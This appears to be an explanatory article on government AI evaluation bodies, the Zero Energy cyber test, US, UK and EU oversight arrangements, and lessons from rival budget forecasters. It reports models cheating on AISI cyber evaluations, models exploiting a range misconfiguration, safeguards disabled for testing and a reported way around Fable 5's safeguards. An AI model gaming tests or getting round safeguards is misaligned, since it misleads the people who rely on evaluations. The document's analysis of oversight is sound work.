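# How governments design AI safety evaluation bodies and the reviewers who check them

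## What government AI evaluators do

Several governments run evaluation bodies, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or unsafe behaviour, and report what they find. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and on dangers that directly concern governments, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, or AI systems that escape their operators' control. The United Kingdom opened the first of these bodies in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit. A year later, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that they had started with no established procedures to follow. By then the UK body had tested 16 models, and ten such bodies had joined an international network.

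Most government AI evaluators can only advise. They test models with the developer's consent and can report concerns to the developer, to ministers and sometimes to the public. The exception is the EU AI Office, which has enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act.

| Body | Began | Parent | Legal powers over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None to block a release; access by agreement |
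| US centre (AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, now CAISSI) | 2024 | Department of Commerce | None to block a release; access by agreement |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Can demand information and test a model; the Commission can restrict or recall it |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None to block a release |
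| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University, with the state media and technology regulator | None to block a release |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None to block a release |

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration then dropped "safety" from the name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November 2026 that it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research. Its legal basis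 is weak; a bill to write the centre into law passed the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

These bodies also do not certify AI systems. Ilott and Leung said that the UK tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. The reasons are as much scientific as legal. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called the science too new to support confident assurances that a given system is safe. An evaluation body's verdict is therefore an expert opinion based on experiments, and it is only as credible as those experiments and experts.

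### One evaluation, from access to advice

The UK institute's hardest computer-security test to date is Zero Energy, a simulated company network of the kind called a "cyber range". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how two general-purpose OpenAI models broke into the network without human help.

The tester first needs the model, and the version the developer supplies matters a good deal. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI spent four days in November, starting on the 10th, testing an early version that had not yet gone on release and whose cyber safeguards were switched off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Safeguards are the measures that make a public model refuse to help with an attack. If they stay on, the model may refuse, the test records a failure, and the tester learns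 nothing about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. CAISI, the US centre, works the same way, and said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI acknowledged that a result from a model without safeguards doesn't describe the product that the public can use.

Evaluators then choose which threat to test. In 2024, AISI described its method as writing down a path from an ability to a harm (for example, from skill at coding to an attack on critical infrastructure) and designing tests along that path. In this case the harm was an AI agent breaking into a well-defended company on its own. AISI spent five months building a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer-security authority, helped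 review the architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, a single sign-on service, a dedicated machine for administrators, protected internal traffic, and automated defences on individual computers. The agent's task was to gain administrative control of the research zone. Earlier AISI ranges had contained a weakness for the model to find. This one had no deliberate way in, and the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the target, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

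Zero Energy, the mock company, had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud services, no real users and none of the old clutter that real networks accumulate. The designers also switched off one standard Windows protection because it clashed with the simulation software. Some of these omissions make the attacker's job easier and some (probably the missing clutter) make it harder, and nobody can combine their effects into a single correction. Someone had to decide that the mock company was similar enough to a real one to be worth attacking, and a different team could reasonably have set a different standard.

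Testers next try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model tools and supporting software, sometimes train it further on similar tasks, and let it run for longer. Results depend heavily on elicitation. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run at five hours, the model would have failed all twelve attempts, just as GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed all of its own. A body that then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra posed no danger to well-defended networks would have committed a *miss*, which means judging a dangerous model acceptable.

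Evaluators routinely set such time and budget limits. AISI noted in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the ability they measure. In work with Irregular, a private evaluation company, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when testers raised the cap. Results can also become outdated. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish an AISI range called Cooling Tower, but AISI reported that a later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Quick tests can also miss what slower ones would reveal. The scheme AISI described in 2024 begins with days of automated tests and moves to weeks of expert work only when the first results look worrying, so a miss in the automated tests may end the inquiry. AISI listed this as an open problem.

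Scoring this evaluation looks relatively easy because the agent either gained control of the research zone or it didn't. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short, which left a small decision about whether to report 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12. Other evaluations require far more judgment from the grader. For open-ended questions about biology, AISI has used AI graders that follow an expert's marking scheme and checked their scores against human ones. In "uplift" studies, it compares how people perform a task with and without a model's help.

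Even when an evaluation is scored yes or no, someone needs to check how the model got a yes. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the exercise may get credit for a skill it lacks. This could lead to a *false alarm*, in which an acceptable model is judged dangerous. False alarms delay products, lead to wasted precautions, and make people less attentive to the next warning.

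Zero Energy had a similar flaw, though its own builders introduced it. A mistake in the network's configuration let both models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, and AISI's review did not catch it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. AISI kept the runs, disclosed the error, and promised that the next version would test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Keeping the runs seems defensible, since the models still had to defeat the hardened systems in the interior. But the results don't show how often the models would have got in from outside, where most attackers start.

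The median successful run cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the medians are typical, all 23 successful runs together cost around $7,000, which must be a small fraction of the cost of five months' specialist labour on the range. Anyone who already has the range and the model can therefore repeat the test cheaply, but building a different range to check whether the first was misleading would mean paying most of the original cost again.

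After reporting the scores, the evaluator writes a judgement that goes beyond what it measured. AISI wrote that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help". It also said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI defines two ways to meet that threshold. One is to devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. The judgement therefore depends partly on whether a small mock network counts as hardened if it has strong controls, one missing protection and nobody monitoring it.

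Irregular also examined GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's finding, because the two evaluators used different targets and "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than the one AISI set. Irregular is an example of a *second reviewer*, meaning any organisation able to test the same model, or recheck the same evidence, and reach its own conclusion. Its report gives readers a reason to ask what "hardened" means before relying on either verdict, which a longer AISI report could not have done.

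AISI was more willing to say in which direction its figures might be wrong. It treats them as a minimum, because better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could all raise them. AISI had already underestimated the models in its own forecast. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

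The last step is for someone with a decision to make to use the results. OpenAI made the release decision for GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published. The test's visible effect was on defenders. On the day of publication, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes his caution that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". Haigh nonetheless thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.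 AISI had tested only one mock network and had not measured this, so his judgement rests on the NCSC's knowledge of how British firms run their systems.

Ministers receive the institute's work as trends and conclusions, without details such as the router settings and time limits. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* explains that when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", his warning drew on AISI research into how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing.

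### When only one body can run the test

A minister who doubted the Zero Energy result would have no source other than AISI on how these models perform on this network. The NCSC, the obvious alternative, helped to review the range and has already based public advice on the result. Irregular tested only one of the two models and used different targets. OpenAI has the models but also an interest in the answer. AISI therefore has an *advisory monopoly*, which means that decision-makers can get technical advice on a question from only one place.

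A government evaluator can have a monopoly on answering one question and face competitors on another. In July 2026 the British body and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Any competent laboratory could have repeated that work. But by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models that no outsider could obtain. The Commerce Department had named it industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for such testing, and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* calls it the federal entity responsible for evaluating frontier models. Specialists from other agencies can take part in its tests, which adds expertise but doesn't by itself give the president or Congress a separate verdict. Similarly, the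 British and American bodies produced a single assessment of Kimi K3.

*Contestability* is the practical ability of outsiders to obtain the evidence behind a judgement, challenge the judgement and have the challenge answered. It is separate from the number of bodies that produce judgements. The idea has a longer history in political theory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI governance the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people escape arbitrary power only if they can challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. The definition used here is less demanding because it includes no right to override, but it still requires more than publication.

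Outsiders can only partly contest Zero Energy. AISI released a technical report with a long list of caveats, which a security specialist can use to argue that the missing defenders or the disabled protection undermine the conclusion. But the specialist can't rerun the test, which requires both the range and a copy of the model with its safeguards off. Readers also could not have guessed from the success rates alone that the configuration mistake had started the models inside the network. The public knows about the mistake because AISI chose to disclose it.

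## Finding out whether one agency's judgement goes unchecked

An adviser that can't make decisions can still have a lot of power if it is the only adviser. It knows more about the subject than the minister or legislature it serves (its *principal*, in economics), and it chooses which findings and options to present. The principal also has no other adviser to compare it with, so careful and careless work can look much the same. Most of the theory on this comes from arguments about government budgets, and only part of it applies to AI evaluation.

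### The sole adviser in theory

The economist William Niskanen gave the classic account in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, a government bureau wants the largest budget it can get, and the legislature pays a lump sum for a whole programme instead of a price per item. Bendor and Moe (1985) list the bureau's advantages in this bargain. It has a near monopoly on information about its true costs, knows what the legislature would be willing to pay, and can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the committees that deal with it often want a lot of what it produces.

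An evaluation body that alone knows its costs can get a ministry to buy more evaluations than it otherwise would. Suppose the first AI evaluation in a year is worth £10 million to the ministry, the second £9 million, the third £8 million and so on, and each costs £6 million to run. A ministry that knew the cost would buy five, worth £40 million, for £30 million. But the body can offer nine for £54 million, or none at all. Nine are worth exactly £54 million, so the ministry has no reason to refuse, even though the last four cost £10 million more than they are worth and cancel its gain from the first five. If the ministry asks about a smaller programme, the body can exaggerate its cost. That exaggeration is central to the model as Friedman retells it in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*.

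This argument has been a poor predictor of AI evaluators' budgets. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. But the argument's point about information still applies, because no minister could have known whether AISI needed all five months to build Zero Energy, or whether the money would have been better spent on a biology test.

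Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, replied that the legislature can bargain too. They examined the range of deals the two sides might reach and found that a bureau seeking a bigger budget does not necessarily produce too much. In the example above, the ministry could conceal how much it values evaluations and make the body quote a price for each one before deciding how many to buy. At £6 million the body sells five and collects £30 million. At £7 million it sells four and collects £28 million, and below £6 million it loses money on every sale. The body would therefore do best to quote its true cost of £6 million.

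Miller and Moe also found that competition and privatisation, the usual remedies proposed for monopoly bureaus, do not necessarily improve matters. A government should therefore check whether it could get what it needs by questioning its existing evaluator better before it pays for a second one. Better questioning has limits, though. Niskanen later accepted that legislators can monitor bureaus, but argued that they stop well short of full control because monitoring is expensive (reading notes at adambrown.info summarise the argument). Even a clever purchasing rule that exposes an evaluator's costs can't reveal whether the evaluator is right that a model is dangerous.

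Niskanen's bureau takes advantage of what its principal doesn't know. An adviser can also defer to what the principal already believes, and Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993) explains why. In its model, a manager pays a worker to investigate something. He has only a rough impression of the truth, so he can judge her report only by comparing it with that impression. If she has no idea what he thinks, she does best to report honestly, because her best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at his impression. Once she picks up hints of his impression, she does better by shading her report towards it.

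Suppose she estimates from her tests that the chance of serious misuse is 60%, but she gathers that he expects about 10%, so she reports 30%. He takes this as independent evidence, unaware that she moved the figure towards his own estimate. He could remove the temptation by paying her the same whatever she reports, but then she would have little reason to investigate properly.

The model assumes that the manager has no other way to check the assessment. A minister with one evaluator is in nearly the same position. A successful attack may later reveal a danger that the evaluator missed, but a false alarm rarely comes to light, because nobody learns what a withheld AI model would have done. A second test gives the minister something to compare the first with, though it helps less if both reviewers know what the minister hopes to hear.

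Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. In Prendergast's terms both could be right, because an adviser who works close to the boss gets more attention and also more hints about what the boss thinks. There is no public evidence that the arrangement has changed a finding.

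### Six questions to ask

A sole adviser's power comes from particular arrangements, and most of them are visible from outside. Six questions find them:

1. Who can get the model? Without a copy, a critic can only argue about the method.
2. Who sees the raw results? These are the records of what the model did in each run, where a reader could spot a configuration mistake or a model that cheated.
3. Who sets the threshold? Whoever defines "dangerous" can change the verdict without changing the test.
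4. Who may publish? An evaluator that needs permission may have to stay silent when its findings are unwelcome.
5. Who can order a second test? Doubts are of little use to someone who has no power to act on them.
6. Who must answer a challenge? Officials can simply wait out an objection if nobody has a duty to reply.

If the answer to most of these questions is the same organisation, no one checks its judgement, however many agencies attend its meetings. Access probably matters most, because no one can run a second test without it. The answers below are as of December 2026.

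| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | AISI, if the developer agrees | AI Office, by legal demand |
| Seeing raw results | Agencies in a classified process; developers "as appropriate" | AISI, which decides what else to release | AI Office and any experts the Commission appoints |
| Setting the threshold | NSA Director, for cyber abilities; classified | No legal threshold; AISI has used a developer's own | The AI Act and the Commission; public |
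| Publishing | No duty on anyone | AISI publishes by choice | Commission must list the models it designates |
| Ordering a second test | Nobody named | Nobody, without the developer's consent | Commission |
| Answering a challenge | Nobody named | Ministers, to Parliament | Commission, to the developer and the EU courts |

The American answers come mainly from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that in May he had abandoned a draft asking developers for 90 days' early access, and that the final version asks for at most 30. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a procedure.

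Under the order, officials maintain a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA Director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using any part of this procedure to create a compulsory licence.

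The civilian evaluator has a small part in this. The order only requires the agencies building the benchmark to consult the Commerce Department on its design, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American centre's parent, although Tom's Hardware named NIST as one of the builders. The NSA Director does not have to consult Commerce or NIST about a particular model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also omits them from its list of the offices responsible for the benchmark and the access scheme.

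The NSA and the civilian centre therefore give the government at least two organisations that could test the same model, but the order includes no step in which one checks the other. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a dispute about biological weapons.

The threshold is hard for outsiders to contest. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Linklaters, another law firm, pointed out that developers may not know exactly where the threshold is until the NSA Director has ruled on their model. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that disputes a ruling would have to rely on some other law.

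There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark's contents secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it which weaknesses worry the government. But the secrecy covers much more than the test questions. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential, and neither they nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

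The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. The AI commentator Marcus (2026) called this result "very partly" successful in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

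American developers have also promised some outside checking. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the president on 29 September that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external audit and a board review. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. An external auditor could in principle become a second reviewer of a model that the government has tested, but the published commitments give federal officials no power to make the auditor look again.

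Britain's institute is less secretive, but it is mostly open by choice, including about the configuration mistake on Zero Energy. The company under test had written the "Critical" standard that AISI applied there. A developer that disliked AISI's methods could decline to supply its next model, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Parliament can question ministers and officials about a result. People can also file freedom-of-information requests with the institute's parent department, subject to exemptions for security and commercial secrets, but neither route gives a sceptic a copy of the model.

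On paper, the European Union has the best answers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model for its own staff or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. An advisory panel of scientists can also alert the AI Office to a suspected danger. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is public, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. But the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. The classified American benchmark is meant to measure the danger itself, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

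One weakness of the European arrangement is that the Commission appears in almost every row of the table. It employs the evaluators, appoints the independent experts, can amend the threshold and decides on penalties. Developers can take it to court, but EU judges have traditionally given the Commission wide latitude on complex technical questions and looked mainly for manifest errors. A court might overturn a decision if the Commission refused to hear the developer, yet uphold one that relied on a poor elicitation method. The Commission has only been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge it by.

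### When officials ignore the evaluator

The six questions apply only if the evaluator's judgement affects the decision. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration made its most drastic decision yet about an AI model, and the evaluator's judgement seems to have had very little effect on it.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Officials asked Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, for feedback. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told them about a way around the safeguards, according to Politico reporting summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Within a day the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director, the White House chief of staff and others had met to decide on a response. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's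 chief executive, Dario Amodei, but could not persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The Commerce Department's export-control office then ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the danger. The company said it had received only verbal evidence.

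Anthropic said that in the weeks before launch the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none of them had found a method that defeated them across the board. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, seems to have tested the model again only days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head, Chris Fall, also reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. CAISI sits in the same department that issued the order, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations "seem to have had little influence", and described the ban as the outcome of a struggle among advisers and business leaders with access to the president.

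Commerce restored access to Mythos for a list of trusted organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). An order signed four weeks earlier had ruled out using its voluntary scheme to create compulsory preclearance, but Lutnick's department approved Fable under a different law. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners at the White House's request.

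Amazon had in effect acted as a second reviewer and reached a different conclusion from the first. It may have caught something that the official testers had missed. Anthropic did build a new filter afterwards, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests, though it might have done so simply to end the ban. But the warning may have been a false alarm. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that rival models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the warning, but according to Hoefer, at least one security researcher who saw the work also disputed that it was a jailbreak.

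A written comparison of Amazon's evidence with CAISI's could have settled much of this, but the government has published neither a comparison nor its order to Anthropic. CAISI could not publish a comparison itself because the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments that same month. The public's main account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers have only the word of Anthropic, the company under evaluation, for this, but if it is accurate, the government's own evaluator had a favourable opinion of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the ban.

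A president can have good reasons to overrule a technical agency. One single-source report suggested that officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and tests of Fable's safeguards would not show whether it had. Anthropic said that nobody had raised the issue with it. But an outsider can't tell a considered decision to overrule CAISI from a failure to read its results.

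An unchallenged evaluator and an ignored one need different remedies. Decisions on which the evaluator and the decision-maker initially disagreed show which problem a government has. If officials always end up adopting the evaluator's view and nobody else can test the model, a second reviewer could catch mistakes that now go directly into policy. If officials reject the evaluator's advice without giving reasons, they would probably ignore a second reviewer too. They first need a duty to respond, such as a *comply or explain* rule, which requires a decision-maker to follow the advice or publish reasons for not following it.

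By this measure, the United States needs the duty to respond more urgently than it needs another laboratory. Britain is probably closer to having an evaluator that nobody challenges. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. She can take the institute's findings directly to the prime minister, but a prime minister who doubted them would be seeking advice from one of the people responsible for them.

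## What happened when governments gave themselves a second adviser

Governments have sought second opinions on their budgets for at least fifty years. Budgets make a good test of whether a second adviser helps, because every forecast of revenue or spending can eventually be compared with the actual figure. A rival budget office in Washington doesn't seem to have improved forecasts, but councils that review a government's forecasts in public probably have.

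### A rival for the White House

Until the mid-1970s the US Congress depended on the president's budget office, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), for estimates of what the government would raise and spend. By 1974 many members, especially Democrats, doubted that President Nixon's OMB was objective, and Congress passed a law creating its own Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Supporters also expected OMB's analysts to do better work once a rival office could embarrass them.

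*Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?* (Krause and Douglas, 2006) tested that expectation on OMB's forecasts of tax revenue and spending for fiscal years 1947 to 2001. It compared the change OMB predicted each year with the change that occurred, allowing for economic growth, the deficit and party control. If the forecasts had been perfect, a predicted rise that was $10 billion larger would have meant an actual rise that was $10 billion larger. Before the CBO opened, the actual rise was about $6.2 billion larger for revenue and $4.5 billion larger for spending. Afterwards both figures fell to almost nothing, so OMB's predictions of how much the budget would change had become nearly useless.

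The evidence for a collapse is weaker than those figures suggest. With only 54 years of data, a shift this large would turn up by chance roughly one time in eight or nine even if nothing had changed. The evidence of decline is somewhat firmer when Krause and Douglas look only at the size of spending changes and ignore their direction. But the law that created the CBO also moved the start of the fiscal year from July to October, so a forecast published in January had to reach three months further ahead. That could have made forecasts worse even without a rival, and none of the study's listed controls allows for it. Still, the data make it very unlikely that the CBO brought the large improvement its supporters had expected.

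The CBO's own forecasts were no better than OMB's. From 1977 to 2001, Krause and Douglas could not tell the two agencies apart statistically, and both reacted too little to changes in the budget. Their errors also rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91 for revenue and 0.86 for spending, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Averaging two equally good forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.91 reduces the typical error by about 2%, compared with 29% if the errors were unrelated. Mistakes like these are *shared errors*, which reviewers make together because they have the same data, methods, staff or pressures.

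Krause and Douglas attribute the similarity to imitation. An agency that is wrong alone can expect punishment, so each has a reason to keep its forecasts close to the other's, and staff in the two offices also settle technical questions together. They also cite a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.99 in the part of each year's change that the forecasts left unexplained. This is probably weaker evidence than they think, because both calculations start from the same actual budget and neither agency's forecast explained much of it, so the two remainders would look alike whether or not anybody copied. A recession that surprises one office will usually surprise the other too. The cause hardly matters to members of Congress, since in either case they could seldom have learned from the CBO's forecast that OMB's was wrong.

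The two offices did disagree about what the president's proposals would cost. Engstrom and Kernell (1999), in *Serving Competing Principals*, measured the gap between OMB's and the CBO's estimates of 22 proposed budgets, from 1978 to 1999. When one party held the White House and the other held both houses of Congress, the gap was about $20 billion wider on spending and $24 billion wider on the deficit (in 1992 dollars) than when one party held all three. When each party held one house of Congress, the gap widened by less, and the increase could have been due to chance. In 1990, under divided government, the CBO put the deficit $73 billion higher than OMB had a month earlier.

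These sums are small beside the whole federal budget, which is why the two offices can look nearly identical in one study and partisan in another. But according to Engstrom and Kernell, the sums typically covered most of the money available for new programmes and tax changes, which was what the politicians were fighting over.

The study can't show which agency gave in to political pressure, and party control explains only a small part of the gap's year-to-year variation. Both agencies did face pressure. President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, later boasted of fudging numbers to help the president negotiate. In 1998 the Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, threatened to review the CBO's structure and funding because Republicans thought its revenue estimates were too cautious.

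Engstrom and Kernell did not find the partisan pattern in the revenue estimates, perhaps because the Treasury also published revenue forecasts and an outlier would have stood out. They also found none in the two offices' "baseline" estimates, which assume that current policy continues. A baseline can soon be checked against what happened, but an estimate of the president's budget hardly ever can, because Congress hardly ever passes that budget as written. So the two advisers drifted towards their bosses' positions mainly where nobody could later prove them wrong.

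The CBO made it easier for Congress to challenge the president's budget figures, even if the average forecast became no more accurate. Before the office existed, a committee that disliked those figures could only complain about them. In 1990 it could present a rival figure, with a professional staff to defend it. This may be why Congress has kept the office.

Krause and Douglas were arguing against an older, more hopeful literature, in which they include Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985). Bendor compared transit planning in the San Francisco Bay Area, Minneapolis–St Paul and Washington, D.C., and favoured giving the same public task to more than one agency. The regions differed in geography, finances and politics, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a second planner, and nobody can observe how well the rejected plans would have worked. Still, rivalry might help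 planners more than forecasters, because a second transit agency can propose buses where the first considered only rail, while a second budget office produces another estimate of the same number, usually from the same data.

### Outsiders who need the insider's information

The CBO had its own staff but was part of the same government. International organisations that forecast national budgets are further removed from national governments, so they might be freer of national politics. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, tested this for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007. They compared the first official deficit figures with the forecasts that each government, the European Commission and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) had published each spring and autumn.

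Governments tended to be too optimistic about the deficit in election years, as earlier researchers had found. The Commission and the OECD were also too optimistic, though less so. Once Merola and Pérez allowed for later revisions to the official data, they no longer found a clear difference between the governments and the two outside forecasters. The problem was worst in the forecasts for the current year published in spring, when a government still has time to correct its course.

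One explanation is that outside forecasters need the government's information and can't get it without taking on some of the government's bias. A finance ministry sees tax receipts early and knows which spending plans are running late. Its forecast errors come from surprises nobody could have foreseen and from any bias it added for political reasons. An outsider who works alone avoids that bias but makes extra mistakes for lack of information. Staying close to the ministry's figure reduces those mistakes but brings in part of the bias.

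Suppose a ministry privately expects a deficit of 3.5% of GDP but publishes 2.5% because an election is near. The Commission's economists, working from public data, estimate 4%. They know the ministry has seen figures they haven't, so they publish the average of the two forecasts, 3.25%. If the ministry's private estimate is right, the economists have halved their error, from half a point to a quarter. But their forecast has gone from too pessimistic to too optimistic, like the ministry's, and a newspaper comparing the two would report that the Commission broadly supports the government.

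The paper's appendix gives a formula for how strongly a supervisor should push a government towards the forecast that public information alone would support. The best weight on the public forecast is σ²(bias) / (σ²(bias) + σ²(information)), where σ²(bias) measures how unpredictably the political bias varies and σ²(information) measures how much error comes from lacking the government's private information. If σ²(information) is three times σ²(bias), the public forecast should get a quarter of the weight. An outsider could use roughly the same fraction to decide how much weight to give its own estimate over the ministry's. Only the unpredictable part of the bias matters, because anyone who knows that a ministry always understates the deficit by one point can add the point back.

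The election result may have a less damning explanation. If governments spend more before elections than they had planned, the deficit will exceed everybody's forecast, including that of an honest outsider who never looked at the ministry's figures. Elections are regular enough that an outsider should learn to expect this, but failing to learn is a different fault from absorbing someone else's bias. Merola and Pérez can't fully separate the two, but they show that the Commission and the OECD, despite their distance from national politics, made some of the same mistakes as governments at the same times.

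Private forecasters did better than governments on at least one politically sensitive question, the budget balance. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) compared official forecasts from 26 countries, mostly up to 2013, with surveys of private economists taken within two months of them. Official budget balance forecasts were more optimistic by 0.26% of GDP for the year ahead and 0.48% for two years ahead, although these comparisons covered only 12 and 10 countries respectively. Official growth forecasts were also more optimistic, by about 0.15 percentage points.

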